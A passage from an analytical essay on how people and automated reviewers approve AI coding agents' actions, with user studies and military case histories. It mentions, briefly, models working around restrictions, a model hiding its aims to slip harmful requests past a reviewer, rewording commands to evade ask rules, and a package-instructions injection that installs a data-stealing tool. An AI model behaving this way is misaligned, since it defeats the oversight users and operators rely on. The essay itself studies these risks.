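GitHub's programming agent, Copilot, instead has an "assisted permissions" mode, generally available since October, in which a language model lets clearly safe requests proceed and sends all others to the user (GitHub, 2026). This is closer to the three tiers, because the person decides the doubtful cases. Auto mode interrupts the user less, but it relies on the agent to accept a refusal and find a safer method, which is a weakness given Anthropic's own October report of models working around restrictions.

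### OpenAI's version

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, starts in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. It works inside the sandbox without asking. It needs approval to go outside, and "auto-review" gives that decision to a second Codex agent.

Auto-review adds no new permissions, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains. It only changes who answers requests that would otherwise have gone to the user. The two systems differ in several ways:

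| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What skips the reviewer | Most reading, edits in the project folder, actions the user's rules allow | Anything the sandbox or the user's rules allow |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages, project instructions, most tool calls | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews, while answering one message |
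| What happens at the limit | The user gets prompts again | Codex stops work on that message |
| Who reviews by default | The classifier | The user |

The Codex reviewer receives tool results, so it can check where a job number came from, but hostile text in those results can also reach it. A user can overrule a refusal for one retry of exactly the same action. The reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it if OpenAI's policy does not let users override that kind of block.

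*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280. The reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person. At that rate, the administrator would get about one question during the whole server update.

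Asking the reviewer only one question a night is attractive if it is the right question. But an agent can do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never looks. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model deliberately hiding its aims could make a harmful request look innocent.

### Who decides what counts as high consequence?

A critic can reply that this approach still requires policy-level approval, because somebody has to write the tiers, and they cover cases nobody has seen yet. For example, restarting server 112 is routine while server 113 is running but serious when server 113 is down, so a list of high-consequence actions has to anticipate the circumstances in which each action might be taken.

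When a team uses an automated reviewer, the vendor often decides which actions it blocks. The original version of Anthropic's auto mode was set to block agents from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that everyone builds on. The current version generally allows it. Agents on teams that kept the default settings can now push to main without approval, and many of those teams probably never discussed the change. Users can add a rule that makes the agent ask before pushing, but the rule matches only commands that begin with the expected words, so an agent that writes the same command in a slightly different form gets past it.

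Supporters should concede that the tiers are a policy and reply that a policy with an "ask" tier is easier to get right. The author of an ordinary allow rule must foresee every case in which the action would be harmful, while the author of a tier only has to recognize that a kind of action *might* be harmful and leave the decision to someone who will know the facts. If she is unsure where restarts belong, she can put them under "ask" and move them later. Asking unnecessarily wastes some time, but wrongly putting restarts under "proceed" might cause an outage.

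Hard prohibitions also help, because nobody has to estimate consequences at the time. The administrator's policy already denies any request to delete a customer database, and she can reinforce that rule by withholding the password required for deletion. Anthropic's hard denials inside the classifier are less reliable, because they are ordinary sentences that a model could misapply.

### When the reviewer makes the agent's mistakes

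The second objection is that a model now makes most of the decisions. Trębacz and colleagues defend a separate reviewer because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which can lead it to treat the need for approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the request. This is a good reason to expect some improvement, but how much depends on whether the two models make mistakes in the same cases.

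Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action once in every 100 actions, and the reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions at random. Then one in every 1,000 of the agent's actions is harmful and gets through. Now suppose a confusing server name causes most of the agent's mistakes and also misleads the reviewer, who then misses 60% of harmful actions. Six in every 1,000 actions are now harmful and get through, although the reviewer might still catch 90% of the mistakes in a test that only included other kinds.

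There is some evidence that the classifier and the agent make the same mistakes. When Anthropic examined harmful actions that its classifier had allowed, the classifier had usually recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it accepted "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push. An overeager agent makes the same error when it treats a vague request as permission for a drastic step. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier does not help if both models misread the same user message.

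The fallback to human approval does not catch these errors either. It returns control to the person after three blocks in a row, but not after the classifier wrongly allows three dangerous actions. It therefore protects users from a classifier that blocks too much and from an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that an automated reviewer is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he doubts that it can stop every attack. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a tool that steals the user's data. The command looks like an ordinary part of the job, so the agent and the reviewer could both accept it. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. In the server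 job, the company could give each sub-agent passwords only for the 20 machines in its current batch.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves, rather than leave them to the classifier. Nearly every server in the update is production infrastructure. The administrator could follow this advice by approving the plan herself, forbidding deletions, and writing an ask rule for every restart of a payment server or database. The classifier would then handle the thousands of smaller actions. She could also schedule the payment servers and databases first, at ten o'clock, so that she can answer those requests before bed.

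## Whether people catch bad actions when asked: studies of software agents

The administrator who answers the payment-server requests before bed still has to refuse the bad ones. In 2026, several research teams tested whether people catch bad requests. The share they stopped ranged from one in seven to three in four, depending on the test.

### One dangerous command per session

The largest test produced the lowest figure. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

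The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that it allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
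| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A cautious company might require both the reviewer and the person to accept a command before it runs. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding the person would raise the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

That is less than expected even from people this inattentive. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands it let through, or about 16. They refused 6, so these commands were probably harder for people to recognise too. But these people were answering every prompt. Someone who saw only a few doubtful commands a day might read them more carefully, and the test did not include such a group.

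Testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. At 600 requests an hour, the administrator would reach her fiftieth prompt in five minutes. But even early in a session, before they had much time to get tired of prompts, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

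The testers were not protecting their own work, and developers who were might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also sells the reviewer that performed best. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so it also matters how often Anthropic's reviewer blocks harmless commands. Anthropic doesn't report that rate for this test. It does report that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, so the reviewer lets most work through.

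### What people refuse in daily use

Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests and 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Anthropic takes the 3% as a sign that many people click through without reading. A low rejection rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, someone who judged every request correctly would reject only 1%. The planted commands are much better evidence that people approve requests without checking them.

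The 39% rejection rate shows that people read enough of a plan to form an opinion and often want something changed. But a user may reject a plan because it uses the wrong software library, changes too many files or solves a problem she no longer has. If ten of 1,000 plans contained a dangerous step and users rejected 390, the rejected plans could include all ten dangerous ones or none of them. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in single requests but not in plans, so its figures don't measure how well people detect danger in a plan.

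Many users have found ways to avoid the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% let the agent run any code through a program such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. In effect, these users have approved very loose standing policies, probably without thinking of them as policies.

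*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) helps explain why. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it collected about agents and users' files. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

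Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

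This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If, for example, the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, severe harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, so the automatic mode would have the higher rate. The comparison is still a useful check on the experiment because it comes from people doing their own work.

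### People who write rules mostly write "ask"

Writing rules beforehand might spare people from judging requests in a hurry. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of errands and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's private messages.

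The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Action approval:** 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- **Automated review:** For 44 people, a model allowed eight required actions and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant.
- **Policy:** 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

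People who wrote policies did worst, blocking 39.6% of the overreach together with their policies, compared with 53.9% under automated review and 59.6% under action approval. After statistical adjustment, policies blocked 20.1 percentage points less than action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap between policies and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

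Most of the rules had decided nothing. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 rule writers faced 245 attempts at overreach between them:

| Rule that applied | Attempts | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

The user had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that went ahead, because the "ask" rules had turned the policy back into action approval. The rule writers approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the action-approval group, who decided on every action. When the assistant asked to read private messages, 17 of 23 rule writers agreed, compared with 12 of 34 people in the action-approval group.

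Part of this difference could come from who received the prompts. People who had written "never" got no prompt, which left a more permissive group to answer. But this can't be the full explanation, because 60.4% of the overreach went ahead under policies even when every automatic block is counted as a refusal. Perhaps people who had written rules felt already protected, but the study did not test this.

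The rules for private information show how hard it is to decide beforehand. All the attempts to read private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any useful work. Yet 23 of the 35 rule writers chose "ask", because they could not know what the assistant would try to read. They were also less strict during the task than in the preferences they had stated before it. In 56 cases, a rule writer had answered "never" to a matching example before the task, but then wrote an "ask" rule and received the request. They approved 24 of the 56 requests.

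Overreach in this study was not always harmful. In the action-approval group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. The money and messages were imaginary. Some of the rule writers joined later and were not randomly assigned. They did not create the gap between policies and action approval, which was 25.0 points in the original randomised sample.

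The result weakens the case for putting doubtful kinds of action under "ask", because asking is safe only if the administrator is likely to answer correctly. If she already knows she would never want an action, such as deleting the last backup of a customer database, "never" protects her much better.

### Why people did better with the simulated assistant

People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, over four times the rate in Anthropic's test. A third experiment helps explain the gap. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers each to judge 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, and the 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45.0% of those.

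| | Paid coding testers | Supervisors of the simulated day | Volunteers with an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | One per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| What people judged | Commands, during coding work | Everyday actions in plain language | Brief descriptions of office tasks |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% |

How often the bad requests came up probably matters most. Someone who sees seven cases of overreach in 18 actions soon learns to watch the assistant closely, while a tester who has approved dozens of ordinary commands has had no such warning.

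The number of prompts also matters, since some testers answered more than 50 and nobody in the other two experiments answered more than 18. But it can't explain most of the gap, because the testers refused only about 17% even early in a session.

The remaining difference is the task. Anyone can understand "read your private messages", but judging a shell command takes technical knowledge. The prompts also interrupted the testers' coding, while the people supervising the simulated day had little to do except judge requests. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes.

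Hossain and colleagues varied what the prompt contained. Volunteers refused 56.7% of the bad requests when they also saw the exact details of the action, and 67.5% when they saw the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. They refused the most, 75.8%, when the prompt also stated what the action would cause in combination with those steps. The last increase is uncertain because each version had only 20 volunteers and the estimate is compatible with no effect.

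Better prompts slowed decisions, from a median of 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33.2 seconds with the best one. At the slower pace, reviewing the 600 requests that the server job makes in an hour would take about five and a half hours. The volunteers also refused more legitimate requests with the best prompt, 14.2% compared with 8.3% with the ordinary one.

### When bad actions are rare

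Those refusals of legitimate requests become a serious problem when few requests are bad. Suppose one of 1,000 requests is bad, and the administrator performs as well as the volunteers with the best prompt. She would have about a three-in-four chance of refusing the bad one, and she would also refuse about 142 good ones. That is roughly 187 mistaken refusals for every correct one.

Few people would continue like this. The administrator would find that her refusals were nearly always wrong and that the agents were falling behind, so she would start to approve more. If she approved everything without reading it, she would be right 99.9% of the time, whereas the volunteers would have been wrong on half their decisions. They therefore had a reason to stay alert that she lacks. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

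Alertness may fade very quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the tests but broke one of the stated requirements.

When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correctly completed task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). The drop fits the idea that a single success can be enough to restore trust, but it is only suggestive, because the 11 cases came from just six people and some defects were much harder than others.

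A company could counter this by planting fake bad requests from time to time, much as Anthropic did in its test. The administrator would then have a reason to expect bad requests and would learn when she had missed a fake one. But this adds to her workload, and she might learn to recognise the fakes.

### Checking without finding

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), even though they had minutes rather than seconds and could read the code, run it and question the agent. Haste is a less obvious explanation for the defects they missed than for errors missed at an approval prompt.

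They usually did check something. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, while testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with all 71 silent defects:

| What the participant did | Cases |
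|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk that was relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop-off was from checking something to checking a relevant risk. For instance, participants often asked the agent to "check the code", which did not require them to think about what might be wrong. In five cases, the participant misread evidence of the defect that was on the screen.

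In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed or failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A second prompt asking the administrator whether she is sure would probably add little. Time spent was a better indicator of success, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the defects and beginners 16.7%, though those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

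These were short exercises with finished code, and the success rate ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another. An administrator deciding whether to permit an action faces a different problem, usually with less time. The finding that people were highly confident after failing applies more broadly, and it affects how to interpret surveys.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Still, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Asking only about high-consequence actions depends on this extra scrutiny. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that should have made them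 look harder, so practitioners are probably less careful than the survey suggests.

### Plans that look reasonable

The danger with plans is that a sensible one can make the work seem sound.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent through the experimental Magentic-UI interface. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In one study, participants ran three tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task produced a wrong answer. Most often, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it, and only three of the six people affected noticed.

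Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then compared ways of summarising finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The percentages are rough because the tasks differed between displays, but the participants' explanations support the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

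The study looked at finished work, but its finding matters for plans too, because a plan describes a process. The plan "Back up the database, install the update, restart the server, check the website" is sensible even if the agent later backs up the wrong database. The administrator cannot catch that mistake in the plan, however carefully she reads it, because the agent has not made it yet. She can, however, check the result against a list of requirements, such as "the backup must contain today's orders".

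Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built that kind of list into a new display and linked each item to the record of the agent's work. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence in wrong answers is worrying.

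Both displays contained the full record of the agent's actions, which may be why the new display helped less than the better prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested. Most of the gain from those prompts came from facts that the ordinary prompt had left out. Supplying missing facts seems to help more than rearranging facts that people already have.

Developers also use plans to save themselves work later. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits on their agents beforehand, drafted plans with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them work. They put effort into plans partly because changing a design is easier than changing finished code. Several, including one who said "I don't care what it does in between," then judged the finished work by the plan,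 assuming the agent had followed it.

An administrator with the same habit might spend half an hour on a good plan, compare the morning's summary with it, and never learn that a sub-agent had skipped the backup check. Approving the plan would then have replaced a later check that might have caught the problem.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that live monitoring was rare because developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. Agents now work for much longer at a time, so the interviews provide little evidence about whether today's developers watch them more.

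### The missing experiment

None of these studies showed participants the same danger as an action, as a plan and as a policy. Anthropic compared requests with plans, but their content differed, and the study of rule writers had no group that approved a plan. Most participants also supervised one agent at a time. The people who ran three web tasks at once came closest to supervising a group, but the researchers did not compare them with people running one. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that "you can't really perceive" what sub-agents are doing, which is a good reason to test how well people supervise groups.

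An experiment could use the server update and hide the same danger, the loss of the only usable backup of a customer database, in three forms. One group of participants would review several hundred requests, all harmless except one to delete that backup. A second group would review the plan for the night, which includes the deletion as a single line. A third would review a policy that lets agents delete any backup more than a week old, which is harmless until the newer backups turn out to be faulty.

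Everyone would have the same total time. Some people would receive the same material without the danger, so the researchers could count mistaken refusals. The number of agents would vary, perhaps one, five or 20. Bad requests would be common in some sessions, while others would have only one.

The experiment could be run with about 1,170 people, only slightly more than Anthropic hired. Three kinds of approval and three numbers of agents make nine groups. If people catch the danger 14% of the time in one group and 28% in another, about 130 people per group would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing several rates of bad requests and adding people who see no danger would require more participants.

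The policies would be the hardest to score, because a participant might sensibly accept the rule about old backups after adding a condition that a newer backup must work. The researchers could not count that as a yes or no, so they would have to run each person's final policy through the same simulated month of updates and count the lost databases.

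## What military practice shows about quick approvals and delegated fire

Nobody can run that kind of experiment with live missiles in a real war, so the military evidence comes from later reconstructions of decisions that ended badly. Official inquiries reconstructed the decisions American air defence crews made in 1988 and 2003. For recent targeting in Gaza and Iran, the public depends mostly on journalists and their unnamed sources.

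### Patriot in 2003

Air defence has relied on policy-level approval of machines for decades. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) traces this to the 1960s, when navies feared that people could not react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. By the late 1970s, the American Phalanx gun could track and target these missiles automatically.

Two settings determine how much standing permission an air defence crew and its machine have. The weapon control status (hold, tight or free) sets how sure the crew must be about an aircraft before firing. The firing mode determines whether an operator or the computer fires. In the semi-automatic mode of the Patriot, an American ground-based missile system, the computer recommends a shot and an operator presses the button. In automatic mode, the system fires at threats unless an operator stops it. A crew may fire in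 self-defence under any status, so the decision to fire can depend heavily on what the computer labels as an attack.

In March 2003, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. Such missiles home in on radars, and the rules of engagement let the crew fire at them in self-defence. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

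The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent the electronic signal used to identify aircraft and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise a false alarm. The board judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

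A person approved this shot, but mainly by checking that it met the conditions of a standing rule, which it did. The worst mistake was in the rule, and the people who wrote it had no missile coming at them. Having time to think about a policy does not help much if nobody uses that time to ask where the policy will apply.

Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), Patriot crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby to prevent another such accident. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, meaning to prepare for a decision about whether to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, making the launchers ready allowed it to fire, and it did.

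In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, but friendly aircraft had filled the sky. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board counted eight of those engagements as confirmed successes and the ninth as probable. It recommended giving operators more control.

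Those figures give two very different error rates. Patriot engaged two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one per 20,500. But it engaged only eleven targets in total, nine missiles and those two aircraft, so 18% of its targets were friendly. The first rate is relevant to a pilot planning a flight, but an officer deciding whether to leave the system in automatic mode should consider the second.

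The second rate can be high even with very accurate software. Suppose a computer mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms, and if there were also nine real missiles, nearly a third of its alarms would be false. Anyone who approves an automatic mode is approving it for a particular mix of friendly and enemy traffic, and that mix can change quickly.

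According to Bode, automation turns operators into supervisors who have nothing useful to do until they are suddenly needed. They then often have only a couple of seconds to decide about a machine they do not fully understand. Bode finds that such difficulties contributed to the shooting down of three airliners between 1988 and 2020 and to the friendly fire of 2003.

### The Vincennes

The earliest of those airliners is the hardest case for defenders of action-level approval. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and military jets. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, authorized the attack on that one aircraft.

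Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the navy's investigation, which recovered data from the ship's Aegis combat system. Aegis had correctly tracked an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought that stress and the crew's expectation of an attack had probably distorted the reports.

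Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. He spent much of that time directing the gun battle, so he had little chance to check what his crew told him.

Rogers, a senior officer who knew he would answer for the decision, approved this single action while the correct data was on his own ship. Requiring a person to decide on each target would have changed nothing, because he did decide on this one. A rule might have helped, such as a ban on firing at any climbing aircraft with a civilian code unless a second person had read its altitude from the screen. But an attacker could exploit such a rule. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors, and the navy had since pressed its captains to defend their ships sooner. That standing policy also influenced Rogers's decision.

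The captain of the Sides, another American ship nearby, tracked the same aircraft and concluded that it was no threat. He was not in a gun battle, which suggests that pressure mattered. But the aircraft was also not heading for his ship, so he had less to fear from being wrong.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call published a report by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, about an Israeli system called Lavender. The officers said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and had at one stage marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target early in the war, mainly to check that the target was a man.

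The Israeli military denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. No public inquiry has tested either account, so the 20-second figure remains an allegation.

If the officers are right, the review of each name was only the last of several approvals. They said that commanders had agreed to rely on the system's lists after a check of several hundred names found it about 90% accurate, and had also set a limit on how many civilians a strike on a junior militant could kill. Commanders had therefore made the important judgements as policies, and the officer who had 20 seconds to review a name was applying them.

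An error rate of 10% would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Checking that the target is a man would not reveal that the system had confused him with somebody else. More time would help only if the officer also had other evidence to study.

The number of names is a weaker excuse for rushed reviews than it seems. Reviewing 37,000 names for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts could finish in about 23 eight-hour days. An army can do that much work if it accepts a slower campaign. Defenders of mission-level approval could point out that the alleged 20-second reviews reflected a choice about pace and staffing, and that approving targets individually doesn't require such haste.

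### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven is Palantir software that combines intelligence and lets staff plan strikes on one screen. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes it as cutting hours or days of work to minutes.

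Maven also included Anthropic's language model, Claude, though accounts of its role differ. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account gives the number of suggestions that people rejected, which would better indicate how much they used their own judgment.

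American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. If ten commanders had split the approvals equally and done nothing else, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. That may be enough time to review a target that analysts have recently studied, but not one whose file needs to be rebuilt.

### The school at Minab

That morning, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children.

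The United States has said little officially. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the strike "correlated" with an American one and called the site an active base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that month that a first internal inquiry had found American forces likely responsible, but the Pentagon had not acknowledged any findings. In June, President Trump still said "I don't think it was us" (AP, 2026).

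A fuller investigation went to Central Command in April. In July, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) demanded the complete, unredacted text. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the November elections. The more detailed explanations of the strike therefore come from unnamed officials.

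The officials' accounts mostly agree about the intelligence. Two sources told CNN that Central Command produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Chennamkulath (2026), *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, found that the database still listed an IRGC facility there. Satellite pictures showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. At least one analyst had noticed the changes years before, but The Decoder reports that the systems involved did not communicate, and the correction never reached the main targeting database.

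Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The alerts were built into the platform that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

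On these accounts, commanders authorized a strike on a particular site as part of a very large batch. They believed it was a naval base, but had been warned that this information might be out of date. Nobody has published how long they spent on the decision. Like the compound that Ekelhof's F-16 pilot bombed, the school was a fixed building that planners could have studied well in advance. The file existed long before the war, but apparently nobody checked it. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, argued that the pace of targeting had left too little time for the deliberation that advance permission is supposed to protect.

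### Whether AI caused the Minab strike

No public source establishes that an AI system chose the school or misread a picture of it. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people.

By September, officials who spoke to Bloomberg had listed heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among several failures, along with old intelligence, the wrong classification of the site and too little time. According to Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, but it did not. The headline goes further than the evidence in the article. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in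 it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The March and September accounts can both be true. People can skip a check because they believe the software has done it, even if the software made no false statement about the target. A commander who relies on the same outdated record as the software is a poor second check.

There were also fewer people left to notice the mistake. Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg report describes deep cuts to the Pentagon's offices for reducing civilian harm. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A Lawfare article argued that the earlier programme, which had hired about 166 people, existed to prevent this kind of mistake. The cuts may have mattered more than the choice between approving one strike and approving a mission, but that is hard to tell without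 the full investigation.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could help, because software can compare every target file with recent pictures without getting tired. But commanders could still bypass the result, as they reportedly did with the alerts they already had. A stronger measure would block approval until somebody has rechecked the old file.

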